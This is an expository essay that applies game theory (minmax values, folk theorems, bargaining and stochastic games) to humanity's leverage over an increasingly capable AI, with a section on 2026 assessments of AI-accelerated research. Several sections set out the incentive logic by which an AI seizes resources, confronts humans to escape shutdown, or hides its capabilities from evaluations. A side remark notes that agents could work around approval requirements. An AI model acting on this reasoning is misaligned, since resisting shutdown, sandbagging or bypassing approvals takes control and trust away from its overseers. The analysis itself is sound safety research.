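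Threats also differ in how much carrying them out hurts the party that made them. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, points out that those who carry out threats bear the direct costs of causing harm and sometimes risk retaliation or legal action. These losses make a threat worth less in Nash's account. In the game with attacks, if the AI attacks instead of taking, a withholding human loses 0.9 and the AI loses 0.5, so D is 0.4 in the AI's favor. With a total of 6, the AI gets 3.2 and the human 2.8.

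If attacking instead left the AI with −1, it would lose more than the human, the threat would be useless, and the split would return to 3 each. The human's minmax value would be 0.1 in both cases. Humans can therefore improve the terms they are likely to get by making an attack more harmful to the AI, even if the attack would hurt humans just as much.

### Is extinction the bottom of the scale?

On Mohseni's scale, humans who hold no resources get 0, which can naturally be read as extinction. They can't get less than 0 in a breakdown either, because δ is a fraction of what they had. But some people would rather die than live through certain things, so their payoffs should be able to fall below 0.

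Negative numbers can represent outcomes worse than extinction. Someone who rates an outcome at −0.632, for example, would be indifferent between certain extinction and a coin toss that leads either to that outcome or to life as it was before the AI.

Humans' minmax value can be negative only if an AI can stop people from ending their participation. If people can always leave, by going somewhere beyond the AI's reach or, at worst, by dying, then their best reply to any attack is worth at least as much as leaving. With the value of death set at 0, the minmax value can't be below 0. But an AI might be able to confine people and keep them alive. It could then hold them below 0, and some equilibria of the repeated game could be worse for humans than extinction. Confining people would take resources that the AI could use for something else, which makes the threat less useful to it but doesn't raise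 the minmax value.

Extinction also undermines the threats that sustain cooperation, because dead humans can't withhold anything. Suppose the AI in the Work/Share game could eliminate the human without losing any payoff and then get a fixed amount in every later round. If that amount were 1, the AI would do better to keep sharing and getting 3. If the amount were 4, the AI would eliminate the human however patient it was, because no one could punish it afterward. The human would still have a floor, with every round after extinction counted as 0, but the even split would then no longer be an equilibrium.

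### One player or eight billion

Treating humanity as one player assumes that everyone follows the same plan and shares the same payoff. If people don't follow the same plan, they can lose what they could have secured by acting together.

Suppose people could stop an AI if half of all data-centre technicians walked out at once, but a technician who walked out alone would just lose their job. Acting together, humanity could secure a good outcome. But all the technicians staying at work is a Nash equilibrium, because none of them gains by leaving alone. An equilibrium guarantees each technician only the payoff they could secure alone.

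A single person's minmax value was close to nothing long before AI, because hardly anyone could hold out if the rest of humanity joined in punishing them. A powerful AI makes more difference to players whose minmax value used to be high, such as a nuclear-armed state, or humanity acting as one, which had no outside opponent.

States and firms would also start from different positions. Mohseni considers a case where an elite of 5 percent controls what the AI depends on, such as chips. If cooperation breaks down, the elite loses 20 percent of its pre-AI payoff and everyone else loses 80 percent, leaving them with about 0.51 and 0.13. Even if the AI cares nothing for humans, the elite stays above its pre-AI baseline until the AI could produce about 92 percent of its full output alone. Everyone else falls below the baseline when the AI could produce only half of its full output alone, unless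 it gives considerable weight to their welfare. This is because the case assumes that they lose more in a breakdown and have less bargaining power. With the elite's values for both, they would stay above the baseline at that point even if the AI gave their welfare no weight. Mohseni adds that the average payoff can be above the baseline while most people are below it.

Kohlberg and Neyman extend Nash's account to many players by asking how each possible coalition would fare against everyone else if each side acted as one player. In their example, a large number of people need a regulator's approval to produce anything. The regulator's position is worth about a quarter of everything they produce. If refusing approval harms the regulator half as much as it harms everyone else, this falls to about 6 percent. An AI that could shut down an economy would be in a similar position.

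The number of players with such power matters too. If two regulators must both approve, their positions are together worth 42 percent of output, but only 8.5 percent if either one's approval is enough. People who depended on an AI would therefore do much better if a rival AI could replace it, provided the two didn't act together.

### Would an AI have any reason to do its worst?

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett argued that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. As Mohseni presents the argument, it takes few resources to satisfy humans who care only about consumption, so an AI with limited goals would gain little by hurting them.

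This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would do its worst, but it doesn't raise the minmax value, which is the same for a kind AI and a cruel one with the same abilities. It bears more directly on the disagreement point. Mohseni agrees that if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything humans have, then δ is 0 and humans keep their 0.632 when bargaining fails. But humans can lose a great deal without any war if the AI outbids them for land and energy. Mohseni notes that even the economics writer Noah Smith, who expects well-paid jobs to survive, makes an exception for the case where energy can be turned into more computing, because starving humans to make more AI could then be profitable.

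Barnett's argument also implies that an AI would have less reason to make some threats. In the game with attacks, the AI threatens the human to make them work, and an AI with no use for human work would have no reason to do that. It might still threaten people to keep them off land it wanted, or away from its off switch.

A low minmax value doesn't mean a bad outcome is likely. Most people have always had a low minmax value, and many of them live well anyway, because others need them, care about them or would be worse off for harming them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 percent chance that an AI will attack and leave humans with 0.01, and otherwise expects humans to get 0.9. Their forecast is about 0.89. If the true chance is 50 percent, the forecast should have been about 0.46, but the minmax value is 0.01 in both cases.

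## How far does that value fall as AI becomes more capable?

As AI improves, both the AI and people gain new abilities, and whether humanity's minmax value rises or falls overall depends on who controls them. The AI's new abilities can lower the value but not raise it, while the value can rise but not fall when people gain abilities they can use without the AI's consent.

### Why new options move the floor in only one direction

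Suppose the AI gains one new action and nothing else about the game changes. For each thing the AI might do, humans get some payoff from their best reply, and their minmax value is the lowest of these payoffs. The AI can still do everything it could do before, so the new action only adds payoffs to this set. Adding payoffs can't raise the lowest one, so the minmax value falls or stays the same.

Now suppose humans gain an action instead. Whatever the AI does, their best reply is at least as good as before, because they can ignore the new action. The lowest number on the list therefore rises or stays the same.

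In symbols, write u(h, a) for the human payoff when humans do h and the AI does a, and V(H, A) for the minmax value when H and A are the sets of available actions:

V(H, A) = min (over a in A) of max (over h in H) of u(h, a).

Giving the AI more actions can't raise humans' minmax payoff, so V(H, A′) ≤ V(H, A) if A′ contains everything in A. Giving humans more actions can't lower it, so V(H′, A) ≥ V(H, A) if H′ contains everything in H. The proof also works if h and a stand for random mixtures of actions, and it doesn't depend on what the AI wants.

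This assumes that the old payoffs stay the same, but a more capable AI will usually change some of those as well. Suppose the AI in the Work/Share game becomes so productive that the human's payoffs double whenever it shares. The human's minmax value is still 1, because an AI trying to minimize the human's payoff would take. Benefits that people get only while the AI cooperates don't raise their minmax value. But if the AI breeds a crop that doubles what people can grow for themselves, the human gets 2 instead of 1 by withholding while the AI takes, so the minmax value rises to 2.

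To raise the minmax value, a new human ability also has to survive the AI's attempts to remove it. If an AI runs a hospital, people get treatments they never had before, but the AI can close the hospital. That would put them back where they started, or may leave them worse off if they have meanwhile shut their own hospitals and the doctors have retired. Losing an action is the reverse of gaining one, so it can only lower the minmax value or leave it unchanged. A vaccine recipe that any human laboratory can follow is much harder for the AI to take away.

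### An AI that can seize everything

Suppose the AI in the Work/Share game gets a third option, which is to seize everything the two of them use and run it alone. Whatever the human does, this leaves the human with 0.1 and gives the AI some amount v.

| | AI shares | AI takes | AI seizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human works** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0.1, v |
| **Human withholds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.1, v |

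The human's minmax value drops from 1 to 0.1 as soon as the AI is able to seize, and then falls no further. The human can get at least 0.1 by withholding, and the AI can hold the human to exactly 0.1 by seizing. The drop doesn't depend on v, so the value would be 0.1 even if the AI gained nothing from seizing.

The human's best possible outcome shrinks as v rises above 1, because every equilibrium has to give the AI at least its minmax value. That value used to be 1, but the AI can now always get v by seizing, so its minmax value is the larger of 1 and v.

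When v is between 1 and 3, the best deals for the human mix rounds of Work/Share with rounds in which the human withholds and the AI still shares. Each extra point for the AI lowers the human's payoff by 2/3 of a point, so the human can get at most 5 − (2/3)v. When v is above 3, the best deals mix Work/Share with rounds in which the AI takes, and the human can get at most 1.5 × (5 − v).

A larger v also makes the even split harder to sustain. An AI that breaks it gets 5 once, and after that nobody can hold it below v. It keeps sharing only if

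3 ≥ 5(1 − β) + vβ, which means β ≥ 2/(5 − v).

| What seizing gives the AI (v) | Human's floor | Human's upper limit | β the AI needs for an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0.1 | 4.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 3.67 | 0.67 |
| 2.9 | 0.1 | 3.07 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.50 | impossible |
| 4.9 | 0.1 | 0.15 | impossible |

From v = 3 on, the AI gets at least as much by seizing as by sharing equally, so no amount of patience will keep it to the even split. But the human becomes easier to hold to that split, because a human who cheats now faces 0.1 in later rounds instead of 1. A β of about 0.41 is enough to deter the human from cheating, down from 0.5.

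The upper limit on the human's payoff falls to the floor of 0.1 when v reaches about 4.93. Above that, no pattern of play gives both sides more than seizure does, and the AI seizes in every round of any equilibrium.

Seizing is also a more credible threat than the attack in the earlier game, which brought the AI less than taking did. Once v is 1 or more, withholding by the human and seizing by the AI form a Nash equilibrium of the single round, so Friedman's simple threat of playing that equilibrium forever is credible. The AI can use it to hold the human to the same poor deal, an average of 0.2 for working in every round. If v is 2, for example, seizure would bring the human 0.1, so a human with a β of 0.96 keeps working.

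A more capable AI would probably make cooperation more productive too. If every payoff in the four original cells doubles, v = 4 has the effect that v = 2 had before, and the human could get up to 7.33. The best case for humans can therefore improve for a long time, as long as the AI can produce much less alone than the two produce together. The human's guaranteed minimum stays at 0.1.

### Does it matter that the AI thinks better?

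An AI might have the same options as before but be better at predicting people. In matching pennies, this doesn't help it against a human who tosses a fair coin every round. The AI can gain only if the human's choices follow some pattern.

Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, asked how large an advantage in complexity must be before it benefits a player. He measured a strategy's complexity by the number of states in the smallest finite automaton that can carry it out. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies an action, and the opponent's action determines which state comes next. The grim trigger needs two states, one for working and one for withholding forever.

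The players choose their machines once, at random if they like. After that the machines run without any further randomness, and each player cares only about its long-run average payoff. In the zero-sum case, let the weaker player's machine have n states and the stronger player's machine m. Ben-Porath proved two things, and they point in opposite directions:

- If m is at least n but grows more slowly than exponentially, so that ln(m)/n goes to 0 as n grows, the weaker player's guarantee approaches its ordinary minmax value. Having n² states, or n¹⁰, brings the stronger player nothing in the limit.
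- If m is large enough, the weaker player gets only its maxmin value without randomising. In the working-paper version, Ben-Porath (1991) gives n² × kⁿ × n^(nh) states as enough, where k and h are the numbers of actions open to the weaker and the stronger player.

In matching pennies, the first case leaves the weaker player with about 1/2 and the second leaves it with 0.

The proof of the second result uses a long process of elimination. The larger machine contains a best reply to every machine the weaker player could have chosen, and it starts with the reply to the first machine on that list. If the weaker player does something that machine wouldn't do, the larger machine moves on to the next candidate. Because the list is finite, it eventually settles on a reply that works forever.

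This takes far more states than necessary. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* showed that it is enough for m to grow like e^(Kn) for some K greater than ln(k), which with two actions means slightly faster than 2ⁿ. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) studied matching pennies under another name. It proved that about 2ⁿ states, times a polynomial in n, are enough for one machine to win all but finitely many rounds against every n-state opponent, and that about 2ⁿ are necessary. Fewer states are enough because the machine doesn't have to identify the whole opponent, only how the opponent behaves while it is losing.

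An opponent with 2ⁿ states needs only n bits of memory. The weaker player's defence is to toss a coin n times, build the results into its machine and repeat the list forever. To exploit this, the opponent has to remember the list, and a machine that can remember any list of n tosses needs a separate state for each of the 2ⁿ possible lists. For a list of 1,000 tosses, that is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, but only 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, of memory. An ordinary computer could therefore exploit a human who repeated a fixed list of "random" choices once it had seen the whole list. Tossing a coin afresh for each choice would prevent this, because past tosses don't help predict the next one.

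The larger player does not even need to randomize. Neyman proved that if the opponent's machine is small enough relative to n, a single fixed list of n actions guarantees the larger player almost its full minmax value. A human with little memory could not distinguish such a list from random actions.

Better prediction therefore lowers humanity's minmax payoff when people's safety depends on surprise, as when someone chooses a hiding place or the date of an unannounced inspection. It makes no difference in the game with seizure, where the human gets the 0.1 by withholding every time, even if the AI predicts it. Ben-Porath also extended his first result beyond zero-sum games. With two players and a less than exponential gap in size, the set of equilibrium payoffs approaches the set in the ordinary folk theorem. Ismail, whose proof relies on humans staying unpredictable, recommends strictly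 regulating digital copies of human brains and banning AI access to people's brains.

Better reasoning could also hurt people by uncovering options the AI didn't know it had. For example, an AI that finds an existing flaw in a power grid's software can switch the grid off. Game theorists define the minmax value as if the opponent already knew its most damaging action, so people who estimate that value from the attacks known today will get a number that is too high.

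### When exchange stops keeping humans above their old level

In the game with seizure, any human payoff above the floor depended on how v compared with what the AI could get from cooperating. Mohseni models the same comparison in more detail and asks when an AI that doesn't care about humans would still leave them better off than before it existed.

Humans again get 1 − e^(−sx) from a share x of all resources, where s is how productive resources are in their hands, and their pre-AI baseline is 0.632. The AI holds the rest, and its output depends on whether humans have enough to keep up their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Call the share they need for that x̄. The AI's output is

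κ(1 − x) if x is at least x̄, and θκ(1 − x) if it is less.

Here κ is the AI's capability, meaning its output per unit of resources, and θ is its independence, the fraction of its full output it could produce without any human contribution.

An AI that keeps everything for itself produces θκ. If it leaves humans a share x large enough to keep them contributing, it produces κ(1 − x). It gains from this only if x is less than 1 − θ, so it will never give up more than that. It also gains nothing by giving humans slightly less than x̄, the smallest share that keeps them contributing, because it would lose resources and still get no help.

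Humans, for their part, need a share that restores their baseline. Setting 1 − e^(−sx) equal to 1 − e^(−1) gives x = 1/s. Both sides can therefore come out ahead only if

θ < 1 − (the larger of x̄ and 1/s).

Suppose the AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands, and x̄ is no more than 0.2. Humans then need a fifth of all resources to get back to 0.632, and a selfish AI would agree to that only up to θ = 0.8. At θ = 0.5, a deal that gives humans 30 percent of resources benefits both sides. The AI produces 0.7κ instead of 0.5κ, and humans get 0.777. At θ = 0.85, the AI would give up at most 15 percent, which is worth 0.528 to humans. That could still be far above their minmax value, but no deal that a selfish AI would accept returns them to 0.632.

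The condition does not depend on capability κ. A more capable AI produces more both with and without human help, in the same proportion, so κ alone never makes humans dispensable. When x̄ is small, the condition amounts to s(1 − θ) > 1. If the AI's need for humans halves, resources must become twice as productive in human hands to compensate. At s = 100, humans would need only 1 percent of resources, and exchange could in principle work until θ reached 0.99. But people need land, food and energy, and Mohseni argues that technology can reduce those needs only up to a point.

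Being below the limit doesn't guarantee humans a good deal. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give people only enough to keep them contributing, or what they would get in a breakdown if that is more. With s = 5 and x̄ = 0.05, the amount that keeps them contributing is worth 0.221 to them, about a third of their baseline, even if the AI depends on them completely. Of the 16,384 parameter combinations Mohseni checked, the condition held in 62.3 percent, but exchange left humans above their baseline in only 36.8 percent. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

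Humans also have leverage if they can damage the AI when bargaining fails. Mohseni writes γ for the fraction of its full output that the AI would then lose. The AI's alternative to a deal is then worth κ(θ − γ) rather than κθ, so it would give up a share of up to 1 − θ + γ. Even with a fully independent AI (θ = 1), humans would stay above their baseline if γ were greater than the share they need.

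Capability does matter here. Suppose people could destroy 30 units of the AI's output. If its full output is 100, γ is 0.3, above the 0.2 that humans need when s is 5. If its full output grows to 1,000 and people can still destroy only 30 units, γ is 0.03 and humans are no longer protected. Mohseni doesn't count such a relationship as mutualism even while it lasts, because the AI would do better if there were no humans.

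### What the model proves and what it assumes

Mohseni proves both the limit on θ and the role of γ. The paper also proves that, with everything else fixed, the human share in the bargain never rises when the AI becomes more independent, when its bargaining power grows, or when humans would lose more in a breakdown.

Mohseni explicitly assumes that greater capability will push these numbers in the wrong direction by raising θ, lowering γ, and increasing both the AI's bargaining power and the loss humans suffer if bargaining fails. An AI would stop depending on people if it could do all the work they do and robots could run the whole supply chain for computing. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have argued that technology can keep creating new tasks for people. If that continued, θ might never get close to 1.

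One of Mohseni's examples follows an imagined path on which θ climbs steadily from 0.1 to 1 while the AI's capability grows a thousandfold. With s = 3, a mutually beneficial deal is possible until θ reaches two thirds, 63 percent of the way along. But humans already fall below their baseline 27 percent of the way along, when θ is about 0.34, because the AI's bargaining power has also been growing. The timing comes entirely from the numbers Mohseni picked, but the example shows that humans can fall below their baseline well before the AI can do without them.

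Horses show how abruptly dependence can end. Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. The horses were as strong as ever, but their owners needed them less.

### How much does AI depend on people in late 2026?

Mohseni recommends monitoring how much AI systems still depend on humans for inputs such as labour, chips and power, as well as how capable the systems are. Labour in AI research has had the most attention so far.

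METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

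These estimates are fragile. Lorica notes that the acceleration could range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

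The same investigation found that people were still in charge of the work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI help rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

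Other evidence suggests a larger role for AI. Anthropic claims that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July 2026 models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research (METR 2026, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

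None of these figures is an estimate of θ, the fraction of output that would remain if people contributed nothing. AI can do most of the work by volume while θ stays near zero. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports Anthropic's own data showing that by August 2026, the AI agents that employees directed interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. That is about 86 percent of their combined hours. But agents spent around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. If they would wait forever when nobody answered, θ for this work would be close to 0, whatever their share of the hours.

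The waiting could also overstate how much the agents need people. Some of it is for instructions and decisions that the agents may not be able to supply themselves, but some is for approvals that the company chooses to require. An agent waiting for approval could carry on if the company dropped the requirement or the agent found a way around it. To measure θ, one would have to let the agents work without people and see how much they got done.

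An AI that did all of its own research would still depend on people to make chips, build and supply data centres, run power stations and repair whatever breaks. If they all stopped, the AI would soon stop too. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, though METR wasn't confident of this. That finding is about how fast AI can improve while people keep supplying the computers, and it isn't evidence that AI could soon supply its own.

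The same dependence lets people stop AI systems. A company can end a training run, and an operator can cut the power to a data centre. It is less clear that they would choose to. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. The minmax value depends on what people are able to do, whether or not they are willing, but one company can stop only its own systems. To restore humanity's floor, people would have to be able to stop every system that could seize what they depend on, including those whose owners want to keep them running.

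## What happens to an agreement while the balance of power is shifting?

The folk theorem assumes that the players face the same game in every round. An AI that keeps improving changes the game, and a deal that suits it this year may not suit it once it can seize everything and run it alone. Game theorists model changing situations as stochastic games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. A stochastic game is always in one of several states, which determines the players' payoffs from their actions. Those actions, together with chance, determine the next state.

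### Folk theorems for games that change

Suppose that control of the power stations has a 10 percent chance of passing between humans and an AI after each round. While humans have control, their floor is 1 a round, as in the Work/Share game. While the AI has control, it can seize everything, so their floor is 0.1. Each side is in control half the time in the long run, so humans can secure about 0.55 a round on average. If β is 0.95, humans can secure 0.64 if they begin in control and 0.46 if the AI does. If β is 0.999, who begins in control matters much less, and humans can secure 0.552 or 0.548 respectively.

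Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, proved that a folk theorem holds for games like this one. According to Renault and Ziliotto (2014), in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, the proof assumes that neither the feasible long-run payoffs nor the long-run minmax values depend on the starting state. Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2011), in *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games*, gave conditions for a folk theorem when players see only noisy public signals of each other's actions, again assuming that the starting state stops mattering. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, assume that the game is irreducible, meaning that no single player can stop it from returning to any of its states. A player who is strong today may then be weak again later, when the others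 can still punish past behaviour.

Permanent disempowerment breaks this condition. If an AI can take control for good, the game has an absorbing state, meaning one it never leaves. Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that a single deviation can then permanently change both which payoffs are feasible and what each player can secure. They also note that any one-round game is the first round of some stochastic game with an absorbing state. For example, a prisoner's dilemma followed by endless rounds in which nobody's choices matter is technically an infinite game, but the players won't cooperate in it however patient they are.

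Irreversible moves can also make the effect of patience erratic. In one of Renault and Ziliotto's examples, either of two players can end the game early and keep 1/2 a round. If neither does, the first player gets 1 a round for a while, and then they switch permanently to an outcome that gives the second player 1 a round. Neither will continue for less than 1/2, so the switch must come when exactly half the discounted total has gone by. This requires β^N = 1/2 for some whole number of rounds N. At a β of about 0.9330, N is 10 and the second player can get 1/2. At 0.935 no whole number fits, and the second player gets 0 in every equilibrium. Renault and Ziliotto acknowledge that the effect disappears if a device can send the players random signals as they play. They also give a more robust example, in which players see only imperfect signals of the state. Depending on the exact β, every equilibrium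 gives each player between 0.25 and 0.35 or between 0.65 and 0.75, and payoffs keep switching between these ranges as β approaches 1.

Dutta's theorem also assumes players so patient that changes of state seem quick to them. But an AI might act thousands of times a day while the balance of power shifts over years. In *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, Pęski and Wiseman (2015) model this by shortening the rounds while keeping the rates of discounting and of change fixed, and they prove a folk theorem for this case too. But they noted in an earlier version of the paper that there may be fewer equilibrium payoffs than suggested by the simple rule that every player must get at least its minmax value after every history.

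### A date that both sides know

Suppose that from round 100 on, the AI in the Work/Share game can permanently seize everything, which would give it 6 a round and leave the human 0.1. Until then it can only share or take. The AI can never get more than 5 a round while the human is still in the game, so it will seize everything in round 100 whatever has happened before.

Round 99 is therefore in effect the last round, and cooperation unravels from there back to round 1, as it does whenever both sides know which round is the last. Even with a higher β, each side gets 1 in each of the first 99 rounds, although working and sharing would have brought 3.

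This unravelling happens because the human eventually has nothing to offer. If seizing gave the AI only 4, the players could agree to switch in round 100 to the earlier lottery deal, which gives the AI 4.2 and the human 1.2 on average. If either of them cheats before then, the AI seizes in round 100. By cheating in round 99, the AI would gain 2 but lose 0.2 in every later round, so it keeps sharing if β is at least 10/11, or about 0.91. For the human, a β of about 0.65 is enough. So they can work and share until round 100, even though seizing gives the AI more than an even split from then on.

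*A Folk theorem for stochastic games with finite horizon* (Marlats, 2015) uses a related condition to prove a folk theorem for long games with a known end. Roughly, the condition is that each player could still end up in a worse equilibrium late in the game.

### A date that nobody knows

Now suppose again that seizing will bring 6, but nobody knows when it will become possible. After each round there is a chance h that the moment has come. The AI will then seize whether or not it has kept its bargains, so only the rounds before that moment can reward it for sharing. The next such round counts for β(1 − h), because it arrives only with probability 1 − h. Putting this in place of β in the earlier condition for an even split gives

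β(1 − h) ≥ 1/2.

With β = 0.95, the players can keep working and sharing for any h up to about 0.47, even though at that level they expect seizure to become possible in about two rounds.

However, this does little for the human. At β = 0.95, a human who gets 3 until the seizure and 0.1 afterwards averages about 2.5 if h is 0.01, about 1.6 if h is 0.05 and about 0.4 if h is 0.47. The AI's good behaviour before the seizure doesn't raise the human's payoff afterwards.

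The even split also survives only if there is no known deadline by which seizure will be possible. If both sides are sure it will be possible by round 100 at the latest, then round 99 is the last in which they could cooperate, and the unravelling starts there, even if the chance of seizure becoming possible in each earlier round is tiny.

### Why a rising party's promise isn't credible

A human who expects an average payoff of 1.6 has reason to act before the AI becomes too strong. Political scientists have studied this problem in wars between states, and Goldstein applies their work to humans and AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*

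The starting point is James Fearon's 1995 model, in which two sides can divide a pot of resources or fight over it. In one of Goldstein's examples, each side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the pot, so each can expect 0.4 of the pot from fighting. Any division that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both than war.

Wars can still happen if the sides disagree about who would win. If humans put their chances at 75 percent and the AI puts its own at 60 percent, humans expect 0.6 from war and the AI expects 0.48, which together exceed the whole pot. Goldstein thinks this kind of disagreement is especially likely between humans and AI. Benchmark scores don't translate into chances of victory, there has never been such a war to learn from, and many people may refuse to believe that an AI could fight one.

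A shift in power can also lead to war, even when both sides know the odds. The side that is getting stronger can't credibly promise that it will keep today's terms once it is strong enough to demand better ones. Fearon and, later, Robert Powell (2006) analysed this commitment problem.

Suppose there are two rounds, each with a pot of 1. Humans would win a war now with probability 0.9, but by the second round their chance will have fallen to 0.1. War reduces the pot to 0.8, and whoever wins a war in the first round keeps what is left in both rounds. Humans can therefore expect 0.72 a round, or 1.44 in total, from attacking now. If they keep the peace, the AI will be able to get 0.72 by fighting in the second round, so humans will keep at most 0.28. Even if the AI let them have the whole pot in the first round, they would get at most 1.28 in total, which is less than 1.44, so they attack.

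The war leaves both sides worse off than an agreement could. If humans got 80 percent of the pot in both rounds, they would have 1.6 and the AI would have 0.4, compared with the 0.16 it can expect from the war. But the AI would have no reason to accept 20 percent in the second round, when it could expect 0.72 from fighting. Humans know this, so they can't rely on the AI to keep the agreement unless something binds it.

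### Would gradual change help?

Goldstein mentions an objection that Fearon himself raised in 1996, that rational parties may be able to bargain through a continuous shift in power. The example supports this. If humans' chance of winning falls only from 0.9 to 0.7, they can get at least 0.56 in the second round by fighting. An AI that conceded most of the first pot would leave them with more than 1.44 in total and still do better than in a war. With more rounds ahead, each shift in power has to be smaller for this to work, because an early victory is then worth more.

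Goldstein argues that AI progress may not be smooth. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as developers trained models with more computing power, and AI systems that improve other AI systems could make progress much faster. Goldstein therefore proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities and ruling out recursive self-improvement, where AI keeps improving AI.

If power shifts slowly enough, the reason to fight disappears, but humans' position still declines. Once their chance of winning falls to 0.1, their payoff from fighting would be only 0.08.

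Some deals also shift power by themselves. In Goldstein's examples, an AI that agrees to let humans keep an off-switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, and humans who agree to let an AI improve itself a little become weaker. Fearon had made the same point about the Golan Heights, where whichever side held the high ground would gain a military advantage.

Goldstein expects that a war with AI would be hard to limit. Human armies have sometimes spared cities or civilians because both sides had cities and civilians to lose, and an AI may have neither. The analysis covers only AI with roughly human-level power. Goldstein says bargaining models don't apply when one side is overwhelmingly stronger, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills.

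### When would humans halt development?

Humans could act early by stopping the AI's development, which is milder than going to war. Mohseni models this choice in two periods. Humans and the AI first strike a bargain. Humans can then preserve that bargain by halting the transition to a more capable and independent AI, or allow the transition and bargain again later from a different position.

Humans halt whenever the later bargain would give them less than the first one. Mohseni proves that if humans would halt at some level of AI independence, AI bargaining power and human losses from conflict, they would also halt at any higher levels, as long as the two sides would still reach an agreement.

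Halting can be very wasteful. In Mohseni's numerical example, the first bargain with an AI that cares nothing for humans gives humans about 62 percent of resources, for a payoff of about 0.84, while the AI produces about 0.76. In the second period, the AI is fifty times as capable and resources are over three times as productive in human hands. If the AI is fully independent by then, it has no reason to give humans anything, which would leave them with about 0.13, so they halt. But if the AI gave them 20 percent of resources, they would get about 0.86 and the AI would produce 80, more than a hundred times what it gets when humans halt.

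Mohseni proves that if the AI can commit in the first period to giving humans a share of resources later, it will do so whenever this benefits both sides, which prevents wasteful halts. The AI may still get almost all the gains, since it only has to promise enough to stop humans from halting. In the example that is about 19 percent of resources, which leaves humans no better off than if they had halted. The commitment also has to hold even if the AI can later outwit whoever enforces it. Mohseni recommends building commitment devices while humans can still halt, because the terms will reflect each side's bargaining power at the time.

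An AI that cared enough about humans wouldn't need to bind itself, but partial care can make wasteful halts more common. Mohseni varied the AI's later independence and bargaining power and found wasteful halts in 65 percent of cases when the AI gives human welfare no weight, and in 86 percent when that weight, the AI's alignment α, is 0.8. An AI with an α of 0.8 gives humans everything in the first period, so they have more to lose by continuing. Wasteful halts disappear only once α passes about 0.995. These numbers depend on the units in which Mohseni measures the payoffs.

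Humans also have to know when to halt. Suppose they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, and that such AIs aren't too common. Mohseni shows that a highly capable AI then hides its abilities if hiding them reduces its payoff by less than (1 − η)V, where V is what it gains by continuing and η is the chance that an evaluation catches it. If V is 10 and η is 0.6, it hides them when the reduction is less than 4. An aligned AI that values continuing does the same, so catching an AI hiding its abilities isn't evidence that it is misaligned. A rule that halts development only above some level of capability therefore encourages AIs to appear less capable.

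### When would an AI confront humans?

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, takes the AI's side of the decision. A compliant AI earns one unit of reward in each round but runs a risk p of permanent shutdown before the next. Alternatively, it can take over immediately, which costs C once and forfeits that round's reward, but removes the risk forever. The two options are worth

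1/(1 − β(1 − p)) for complying and β/(1 − β) − C for taking over.

The risk of shutdown works like h in the Work/Share game. It lowers the weight of future cooperation from β to β(1 − p).

If a takeover carries no penalty (C = 0), the AI prefers it once β is above (1 − √p)/(1 − p), which is about 0.91 for a 1 percent risk. With β = 0.99 and the same risk, complying is worth about 50.25 rounds of reward and a takeover without penalty is worth 99, so the AI takes over unless C is more than 48.75. Saklakov assumes that C is practically infinite for an aligned AI, and the conclusion that such an AI never confronts anyone follows from that assumption.

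The paper also argues that if the AI loses nothing by confronting humans, no peaceful equilibrium exists, because humans who understand its incentives will try to shut it down first. But this follows only if neither side can offer better terms. Suppose β is 0.99, p is 1 percent and a takeover would reduce the AI's payoff by 10. The AI would prefer to comply if humans raised its reward for complying to about 1.8 a round and it could get only 1 a round after a takeover.

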